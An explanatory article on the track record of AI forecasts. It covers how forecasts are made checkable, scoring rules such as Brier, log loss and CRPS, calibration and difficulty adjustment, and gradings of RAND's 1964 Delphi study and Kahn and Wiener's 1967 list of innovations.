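# The track record of institutions that forecast artificial intelligence

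## What makes a forecast about AI checkable, and who makes such forecasts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how this will affect work and society. Think tanks have published such forecasts since the 1960s, and research institutes, schools, survey groups, online forecasting platforms and companies that build AI systems later joined them. Investors and governments act on these forecasts, so it matters how often the forecasters have been right. The older record is little help in judging this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and researchers checked, found that people had mostly predicted the arrival of human-level AI informally, with vague targets and no systematic tracking.

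A forecast is checkable if it is dated and worded so that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it came true. The ruling on what happened is called the resolution. Whoever writes a forecasting question sets the rules for that ruling, called the resolution criteria, when asking it.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the chances of future events, has long experience of writing such criteria. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could read it, look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because the clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell where it came from. Metaculus recommends breaking large, vague questions into sets of smaller ones. For example,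 whether the United States will decline as a world power becomes a set of answerable questions about its rank by economic output, the dollar's place in foreign reserves and public debt, though none of these is quite the same as decline.

### Four requirements

A checkable forecast needs a date, a measurable event, a named source for judging the outcome, and a probability or range. Without a date, a forecaster can always say the event is still to come. The event must be measurable so that people who disagree about the forecast can agree on whether it came true, and naming the source in advance settles whose measurement will count. A probability, or a range if the forecast is of a quantity, shows how sure the forecaster was, whereas "will" alone could mean 55% or 99%.

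Many public forecasts meet only some of these requirements. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He gave a date and a number, but did not specify whose code he meant, how to count it or who would count it.

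Readers made different assumptions about what the forecast left unstated. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to cover all code produced anywhere. The AI safety group Redwood Research chose a reading more favorable to Amodei, code at Anthropic itself, but its estimate still depended on which code it counted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood wrote about seven months after the forecast, estimates that AI wrote something like 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, would bring the figure closer to 90%. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on private conversations with employees. Participants in *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread on the forecast, disagreed over whether lines of code were the right unit, since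 a simple script can generate any number of them.

Amodei judged his own forecast. He told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, narrowed this to many teams. *Claim Chowder* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, was fairly kind a year after the forecast, concluding that Amodei was wrong only in having oversimplified. Metaculus avoids such disputes by having its own administrators, not the question's author, make every ruling.

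Because Amodei gave no probability for the six-month deadline, Redwood Research had to supply one to work out how wrong he had been, and settled on about 65%. Elsewhere in the same conversation, Amodei did give a confidence of 70 or 80%, but for a different forecast, that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. He didn't say how to measure that.

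Careful wording reduces these disputes but doesn't eliminate them. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured animal products at a menu price below $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, and the bettors needed an arbiter because they had not settled what "regularly sell" or "restaurant" meant.

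### Rewriting a vague forecast

If someone had said in late 2025 that "AI will soon transform programming," many people would have agreed, but nobody could have proved the claim wrong, because "soon" and "transform" are too vague to check.

The easiest way to fix a vague forecast is to add a date. "AI will transform programming by the end of 2026" sets a deadline for judging the claim. But a forecaster who was right about the direction and a year off on the timing now counts as wrong, whereas "soon" would have allowed for the delay.

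"Transform" is harder to define. It could refer to what AI systems can do, how widely programmers use them, or what happens to programming as an occupation. Sarma and colleagues call these capability, deployment and societal transformation, and point out that a technologist who expects an early breakthrough and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The share of code that AI writes could serve as a measure of transformation, but forecasters would first have to settle many details, as Amodei's forecast shows. Daily use is easier to count. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 50.6% of professional developers reported using AI tools daily. A forecast with a 70% threshold would therefore leave the outcome in doubt: "By the end of 2026, more than 70% of professional developers will use AI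 tools daily."

This step does the most to make the forecast checkable, because believers and sceptics can now agree on what they are counting. It also loses the most meaning, because use is far from transformation. A programmer who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts the same as one who has handed over nearly all of the work.

The sentence still needs a source, and the obvious choice is the next edition of the same survey. Naming it prevents either side from picking a more favorable poll afterwards. It also narrows the claim from developers in general to those who answer Stack Overflow's survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they may not represent developers worldwide.

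Last comes the probability, say 65%:

> There is a 65% probability that more than 70% of professional developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 Developer Survey will report using AI tools daily, in results that Stack Overflow publishes by 31 December 2026.

Stating a probability lets readers compare the forecaster with others and score them all. However, if the event doesn't happen, that refutes a forecast that it "will" happen but not one that gave it a 65% chance. Only a series of probability forecasts can show whether the forecaster's probabilities deserve trust.

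The rewritten forecast is dull, and it no longer answers the question that prompted it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires that a headline be neither stronger nor weaker than the resolution criteria, so nobody could publish the rewritten forecast under that rule as "Will AI transform programming?"

### What makes a forecast last

Even the rewritten forecast would have been impossible to check, because Stack Overflow changed its survey in 2026. According to Our World in Data, respondents in 2025 had chosen between daily, weekly and less frequent use of AI tools, but in 2026 they selected the kinds of AI tools they used at work. Stack Overflow also stopped asking who was a developer by profession. The forecast required the percentage of professional developers who gave a particular answer, and the survey no longer identified those developers or offered that answer.

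A forecast lasts if its dated text survives, its wording stays fixed, and the measure it uses still exists on the resolution date. Somebody has to keep the text. Amodei gave his forecast in speech, and later readers could argue about his exact words only because the Council on Foreign Relations had published a transcript. Fixed wording protects people who have already answered. Metaculus may revise a question before it opens, but it strongly discourages later changes and typically notes them in both the question text and the comments.

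Forecasters often can't control whether a measure continues to be published, so Metaculus advises question writers to name a fall-back source and to say what happens if the original stops appearing. Without such a clause, people tend to use whatever figure is easiest to find. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used AI agents at work daily, against 14% in the 2025 Developer Survey. The newer figure doesn't settle the programming forecast, because it comes from a separate survey and covers only agents, which are AI tools that carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. A fall-back clause could have accepted that survey, or declared the forecast void if the annual question changed, but it had to be written before the results came in.

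### Benchmarks, AGI and HLMI

AI research produces many events that are easy to measure, such as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems. One well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), tests knowledge in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. A forecaster can ask whether any system will pass 90% by a given date, and the answer usually comes within a few years. Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved concern benchmarks because such questions can be settled this quickly, though a benchmark can fail as a measure before the forecast date arrives.

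The public is mostly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than in test scores. Its arrival could affect nearly every job as well as national security. AGI has no standard definition. Sarma and colleagues mainly use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also describe a proposed measure that compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% on it, and the later GPT-5 scored 57%.

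Survey researchers generally use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term has also had a lower definition, which requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Differences in wording can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem to leave little labour to automate.

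A forecast that human-level AI would exist by a year now past can be ruled wrong, as long as the forecaster said clearly enough what would count. Sarma and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that, because AGI has not arrived, there are no resolved forecasts with which to judge anyone's accuracy about it. No forecast of its arrival can yet be ruled right, so only people who named early dates have had the chance to fail.

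Forecasting platforms try to make AGI forecasts checkable by defining AGI as a list of things a judge can verify. As in the programming example, the list is narrower than the idea behind it and usually easier to satisfy. Sarma and colleagues note that this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

### The institutions and their methods

Forecasts are easiest to check when someone wrote the resolution criteria before anyone answered. Tournament organisers ask selected participants the same questions and compare their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, brought together domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, and superforecasters, who had a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Anyone can forecast on open platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the answers into a community prediction.

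Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, such as the 2023 AI Impacts survey that produced the date of 2047. In a Delphi survey, experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. RAND used this method in the 1960s for a long-range forecast of science and technology. Both kinds of survey produce many dates and probabilities, but respondents may understand the same milestone differently. Trend trackers measure past progress and extrapolate from it. The research organisation METR does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An extrapolated trend becomes a checkable forecast once someone predicts a specific value for a specific date.

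Other institutions make forecasts while doing something else, so readers have to find the dated claims in longer texts. Some institutes argue for a view of where technology is going, as the Singularity Institute did about machines more intelligent than people. Schools teach such a view to students and executives; Singularity University in California is the best-known example. Scenario writers tell a detailed story of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, for example, follows AI systems as they take over AI research. Writers may include dozens of dated details in such a story without expecting all of them to come true together.

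Finally, laboratories announce goals and expectations for the technology they are building. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A laboratory knows things about its own systems that outsiders do not, and it can work to make its forecast come true. It also gains from being believed, because optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

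## How is a forecast scored?

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. This works only for forecasters who gave a probability. For the rest, a grader has to read each prediction and give a verdict such as "true" or "partly true", which depends much more on the grader's judgment.

### Brier score and log score

Suppose Ann gives a 2% chance, and Ben a 9% chance, that an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year, and one does. Both thought this unlikely, but Ben gave it more than four times the probability that Ann did, so he should get a better score under a good scoring method.

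The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

> Brier score = (f − o)²

Ann scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.960 and Ben scores (0.09 − 1)² = 0.828. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

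The log score depends only on *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a minus sign in front, so that lower is again better, it becomes the log loss:

> log loss = −ln(p)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Ann's log loss is −ln(0.02) = 3.91 and Ben's is −ln(0.09) = 2.41. If no system had passed the exam, *p* would have been 98% for Ann and 91% for Ben, and their losses would have been 0.02 and 0.09.

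On the Brier score Ann and Ben look almost equally bad, because both forecasts were nearly as far from 1 as possible. The log loss separates them more clearly because the gap between two losses depends on the ratio of the probabilities. Ben's probability was 4.5 times Ann's, so his loss is about 1.5 lower, and the gap would be the same between forecasts of 90% and 20%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log loss, and their average log loss stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring that draws on football prediction contests at the University of York, MacKay (2025) notes that some people see this as a defect. He compares such a forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing.

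The choice between the two scores can change who wins. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast 100 unlikely events, five of which happen. Ann gives every event a 2% chance and Ben gives every event 9%. Ann has the better average Brier score (0.0484 against 0.0491), but Ben has the better average log loss (0.210 against 0.215). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows more generally that sound scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Organisers should therefore choose a score that suits their purpose before they see the results. Among the large public platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

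The Brier and log scores also differ on questions with more than two possible outcomes. In an example from MacKay, one person gives a football team a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the second person gets the worse Brier score despite giving the win a higher probability. The Brier score also counts the squared errors on the draw and the loss, and the second person's single error of 45 points adds more to the score than the first person's errors of 30 and 20 points. The log score uses only the probability given to the outcome that happened, so it favors the second person. The same issue would arise with a question about which company will have the best AI model at the end of a year.

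### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel write the condition for a proper rule as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where Q is the forecaster's belief, P is her stated forecast, and S is her expected penalty. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

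A simpler rule shows what can go wrong. Suppose the penalty is the plain gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, she expects only 0.30, so exaggerating pays. With the Brier score, honesty gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and exaggeration gives 0.30. If *p* is her belief and *f* is her stated forecast, the general formula is:

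> expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

She can't do anything about the first term, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes.

Even specialists can accidentally design a score that rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with people at forecasting. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index" for it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, because few readers can interpret Brier scores. The index takes the square root of the average Brier score and flips the scale, so that 100% means perfect foresight and 50% means no better than always answering 50%. They first described the index as strictly proper. Readers then pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. In a correction of March 2026,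 the three calculated that the incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities, even under a proper score. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster in third place near the end has good reason to state extreme probabilities and hope to be lucky. When MacKay led York's first tournament with a few matches left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. His remedy is to collect all forecasts before the first match.

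### Forecasts of numbers and dates

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score, or a date. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these. For every possible threshold *x*, it compares the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less with what happened, squares the gap, and adds up all the squares:

> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

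F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less, and *y* is the actual result. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual result was at or below *x* and 0 if it was above. A lower score is better.

Take a forecaster who expects an AI system to score between 40 and 60 points on a benchmark and considers every value in that range equally likely. F(x) then rises in a straight line from 0 at 40 points to 1 at 60 points. If the result is 80, the calculation has two parts:

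> from 40 to 60: ∫ ((x − 40)/20)² dx = 6.7
>
> from 60 to 80: ∫ 1² dx = 20

The total is 26.7. Most of it comes from the stretch between 60 and 80, where the forecaster was certain the result would be lower. If the result is 50, the gap never exceeds one half. The stretches on either side of 50 contribute about 0.83 each, for a total of 1.7.

The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the result, so someone who had forecast exactly 50 points would have scored 30 for a result of 80 and 0 for a result of 50. Someone who had spread the probability evenly from 0 to 100 would have scored 17.3 and 8.3 for the same results. A narrow range therefore scores better than a wide one when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

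A version of the log score also exists for quantities, but it would give the forecast of 40 to 60 the same infinite penalty for a result of 61 as for 80. The CRPS for 61 is only 7.7. Waghmare and Ziegel count this sensitivity to distance among the advantages of the CRPS. However, the CRPS is in the units of the forecast, so averaging a score in benchmark points with one in years wouldn't make sense.

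### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. To check calibration, a grader sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability and counts how many events in each bin happened. The following table shows these counts for 100 invented forecasts by a third forecaster, Carla.

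| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Carla looks somewhat overconfident. Only 80% of the events she gave a 90% chance happened, although with 20 forecasts in the bin this may be bad luck. Her average Brier score is 0.178. The essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* compares a forecaster's actual score with the score she would expect if her own probabilities were right. Carla's expected score was 0.138, so she did worse than expected.

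Dan answers the same 100 questions and gives a probability of 40% each time. Because 40 of the events happened, he is perfectly calibrated. But his forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for, and his Brier score of 0.24 is worse than Carla's.

Statisticians can separate these qualities by splitting the average Brier score into three parts:

> Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

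Uncertainty depends only on the share of all the events that happened. If that share is *s*, uncertainty is s(1 − s), which is 0.24 for both Carla and Dan. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the share that happened in each bin and the share that happened overall, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that happened in its bin, weighted in the same way. Carla scores 0.24 − 0.067 + 0.005 = 0.178. Dan has no miscalibration but no discrimination either, so he is left with 0.24. (MacKay and many others call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

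To be well calibrated, Dan needed to know only how often events of this kind happen, so a calibration chart alone is weak evidence that a forecaster knows much.

### Skill against a baseline

Ann and Ben each repeated a single answer for all 100 of their questions, yet both had an average Brier score of about 0.05, which sounds excellent. Answering 5% every time would have scored 0.0475, better than either of them.

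A skill score measures how much better a forecaster did than a baseline, which is a simple rule that anyone could have followed:

> skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, or 100%. A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they did worse. Ann's skill is 81% against the rule "always say 50%", which scores 0.25, but −2% against "always say 5%". The same forecasts can look very good or useless depending on the baseline, so readers can learn little from a raw score until they know how hard the questions were.

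Published comparisons often use always saying 50% as the baseline. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported ForecastBench scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI system then ranked, or 68% and 60% of the possible improvement over that baseline. The baseline is easy to beat when many questions have a nearly certain answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, found that about half of the questions taken from forecasting platforms had a market price or crowd forecast within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

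For AI progress, the obvious baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40 to 50 points last year. A forecaster predicts 58 for next year, and the result is 63. The forecaster is 5 points off, "no change" is 13 points off, and "the trend continues", which gives 60, is 3 points off. The forecaster's skill is 62% against "no change" and −67% against "the trend continues". When a field is moving fast, beating "no change" mostly shows that the forecaster noticed it was moving.

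The baseline must also have been available when the forecaster answered. Nobody could have known beforehand that exactly 5% of Ann and Ben's events would happen, so the 5% rule is a little unfair to them. Past frequencies are a fairer baseline. MacKay also warns that dividing by the score of a baseline that varies with the events can make the skill score improper, even if the underlying score is proper.

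### When forecasters answer different questions

Most forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who stick to easy ones get better average scores. *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper that adapts methods from educational testing, objects to using the average Brier score as a measure of expertise for this reason. Timing also matters, because a forecast made a week before the deadline is usually easier than one made a year before.

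The simplest solution is to have every forecaster answer every question. The original version of ForecastBench required AI systems to answer all 1,000 questions in a round (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). If a system skipped a question, the organisers filled in 50% for questions they had generated from statistical datasets, and the current crowd forecast for questions from forecasting platforms. They admitted that some would find the second rule generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by copying the crowd forecast from the platforms' websites.

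This method did not work for comparing systems released years apart, because they had answered different sets of questions. The organisers therefore turned to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on it. For questions from forecasting platforms, the estimate is the Brier score of the platform's own market price or crowd forecast. Suppose Carla scores 0.03 on easy questions where the market scores 0.02, and Dan scores 0.20 on hard questions where the market scores 0.24. Carla's raw score is better, but her adjusted score is +0.01 and Dan's is −0.04, so Dan ranks higher after adjustment.

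In a real example from Dominus, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, against the market's 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

Questions from datasets have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty with a statistical model. The model treats each score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question, and estimates all the effects together. A question counts as hard if even strong forecasters did badly on it. The educational-testing approach is similar but also estimates how sharply each question separates good forecasters from poor ones.

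Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.07, so the adjustment can favor someone who answers mostly hard questions. Dominus estimated that this hardly affected the superforecasters. There is still good evidence for adjusting. In a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute that Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

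Adjustment also works less well when forecasters have few or no questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through other AI systems that shared questions with each. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute warned that the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

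### Forecasts without probabilities

Most older predictions about AI came without probabilities, so none of these scores applies to them. A grader can only compare each prediction with what happened and call it true, partly true or false. The share that came true, called the hit rate, depends heavily on the grader's rules.

Suppose a writer published ten predictions in 2016 about the world in 2026. A grader finds four true, three partly true, two false and one too vague to judge. Two of the true predictions, that computers would get faster and that more people would own smartphones, were easy.

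| Grading rule | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only "true" counts, easy predictions removed | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Only "true" counts | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| "Partly true" earns half credit | 5.5 of 10 | 55% |
| Half credit, vague prediction dropped | 5.5 of 9 | 61% |
| "Partly true" counts as true, vague prediction dropped | 7 of 9 | 78% |

A critic could report 25% and an admirer 78% without disagreeing about a single fact.

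Giving half credit to every "partly true" prediction treats very different failures alike. The event may have come two years late, or reached a tenth of the predicted size. The prediction may have joined two claims with "and", only one of which came true. A grader who splits such a compound prediction in two records one hit and one miss, and adds one to the number of predictions scored.

Dropping vague predictions from the total rewards writers for being vague about the things they are unsure of, though it seems fair because nobody can show that those predictions were wrong. Keeping them in the total treats them as failures, which is harsh but gives writers a reason to be clear.

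Easy predictions distort the rate most. If the writer had added ten more about faster computers and more smartphones, the strict hit rate would have risen from 40% to 70% without the writer knowing any more about AI. Removing easy predictions is difficult because events tend to look more predictable once the grader knows what happened. A better approach is to compare the hit rate with a baseline, as with a Brier score. The grader can check how many of the ten items a forecast of "no change" would have got right, or look for what other people predicted at the time. For a detailed scenario, the grader can also compare the pace of events with the scenario's timetable.

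Even when a forecaster gave probabilities, some graders count everything above 50% as a "yes" and check only whether it was right. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, this method gives the same mark to forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 51% and 99%.

Graders can limit these problems by setting their rules before they look at the outcomes and by publishing every verdict with a reason. Readers who dislike half credit can then recalculate the rate.

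Who grades a forecast matters as much as the scoring rules. Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant and tend to read ambiguous sentences that way. They may also have a reputation or a company to protect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, graded his own predictions more generously than outsiders did.

An outside grader has less at stake than the author but may still admire or dislike them, and a verdict like "partly true" leaves plenty of room for bias. It helps if graders don't know who made each prediction and if two or more of them work separately, since how often they disagree shows how much the hit rate depends on the grader. Hiding the author is hard when a prediction is famous, and rewording it to disguise the source can change its meaning. Mixing predictions by believers and sceptics into one list, with the names removed, at least makes it harder for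 a grader to favor one side.

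## How did early forecasts by think tanks and AI researchers turn out?

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, asked experts what science and technology would achieve over the next fifty years, using the Delphi method of repeated survey rounds. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) includes the questionnaires and the results, so readers can check many of the forecasts against what happened.

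Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of them worked for or advised RAND. The respondents formed six panels, including one on automation and one on scientific breakthroughs, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer avoided open discussion because they didn't want famous or eloquent members to sway the rest.

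In the first round, the panel on scientific breakthroughs suggested possible inventions. In the second, its members estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several future periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave the invention a 50% chance of arriving, and took the median of those years as the panel's forecast. In the third round, they told the panel where its members broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared some of those reasons and asked for new estimates.

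This brought the answers closer together. Across the panels, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about 63% of its original width, but on the automation panel it shrank only to 73%. Closer agreement doesn't make a forecast more accurate, and some of the narrowing came from rewording the questions.

The median forecast for machine intelligence in Gordon and Helmer's study moved 40 years earlier, mostly because the question became easier. They first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The median answer was 2030, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median fell to 1995. After they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams,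 it fell to 1990, with the middle half of the answers between 1984 and 2000.

### What happened to RAND's items

The automation panel estimated dates for 25 developments, twelve of which are in the table below. Gordon and Helmer plotted most of the median dates on a chart and gave only some as figures, but they listed the developments in order of median date. Any range of years in the table comes from the nearest developments on that list with a stated date.

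| Item | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link from stores to banks to check credit and record transactions | 1974–79 | Happened roughly on time. Electronic card authorisation began in the 1970s. |
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–79 | Happened on time. The Lexis database opened in 1973. |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About 40 years late. Fluent translation became common with the neural systems of the mid-2010s. |
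| Office automation that displaces 25% of the current workforce | 1974–79 | No clear verdict. The item does not say whether people who found other work count as displaced. |
| Widespread automatic decision making by management | 1979 | No clear verdict. Managers used computers widely, but the item does not say how much they had to leave to the machine. |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | No clear verdict. Experimental programs did this in the 1970s, but few doctors used them. |
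| Production-line computers with "motivation by education" | 1979–90 | No clear verdict. The item does not say what motivation means in a computer. |
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection and housework | 1979–90 | Did not happen by 1990. Robot vacuum cleaners became popular in the 2000s. |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Did not happen by 1990. General systems that could read both the questions and the diagrams arrived in the 2020s. |
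| Universal language arising from automated communication | 1990–2010 | Did not happen. |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Did not happen by 2010, although some cars could keep their distance from the car in front. |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 | Did not happen. Experimental implants let paralysed people control computers, which is a more modest achievement. |

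A median date is the year by which the middle respondent saw a 50% chance of an item happening, so about half of a well-calibrated panel's items should happen by their median dates. Of the eight items in the table with a clear verdict, only two did. Eight items are too few to measure calibration, and another grader might change one or two verdicts. Both successes required computers only to store, send and find records. The items that required a machine to handle language well or do physical work in ordinary surroundings came decades late or not at all.

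Respondents also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If the IQ item followed this pattern, its 90% year was about 2011, and that forecast was wrong too.

Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. They admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of a gradual change. The forecasts about translation show how much the wording mattered. The panel on scientific breakthroughs expected "automated language translators" between 1971 and 1975, but did not specify their quality. Because the US Air Force began using the Systran program for rough translations from Russian in 1970, a generous grader could count this forecast as correct. The automation panel's version, which required correct grammar, was wrong by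 decades.

RAND's own *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) concludes that many of the study's predictions came true, and gives artificial organs as an example. That may be fair to the study as a whole, but correct predictions about medicine don't show that the experts understood machine intelligence.

### The Hudson Institute's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

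Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were most accurate when they depended on cheap, connected machines. Businesses came to use computers everywhere, communication across the world became inexpensive, and people carried two-way pocket phones. Forecasts that required machines to act or judge for themselves were less accurate. Kahn and Wiener expected widespread use of robots, but by 2000 robots were common only in factories. Another forecast combined several kinds of professional help from computers, including literature searches, translation and medical diagnosis. By 2000 literature searches were routine, but automatic translation was poor and few doctors relied on computers for diagnosis, so a grader could call the forecast true, partly true or false.

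Kahn and Wiener's forecast of automated grocery and department stores failed for a different reason. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that such stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed every forecast on Kahn and Wiener's list. He had eight people with backgrounds in industry and academic science separately rate each one on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

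About 45 of the 100 forecasts were judged correct. Albright also sorted them into nine fields, including defense, materials, health, and infrastructure and transportation. In computers and communication, about 80% were correct, compared with less than 45% in the other eight fields combined.

Albright's scale is stricter than it looks because it mixes accuracy with how impressive the prediction was. If seven judges gave a correct but unremarkable forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and fail. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

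Kahn and Wiener insisted that they were not trying to predict the future, but they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser is inclined to read this as an expectation that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen. If so, they were extremely overconfident. Giving every item a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from giving every item a 50% chance. For the items on computers and communication alone, the score would have been about 0.17, which is better than 0.25.

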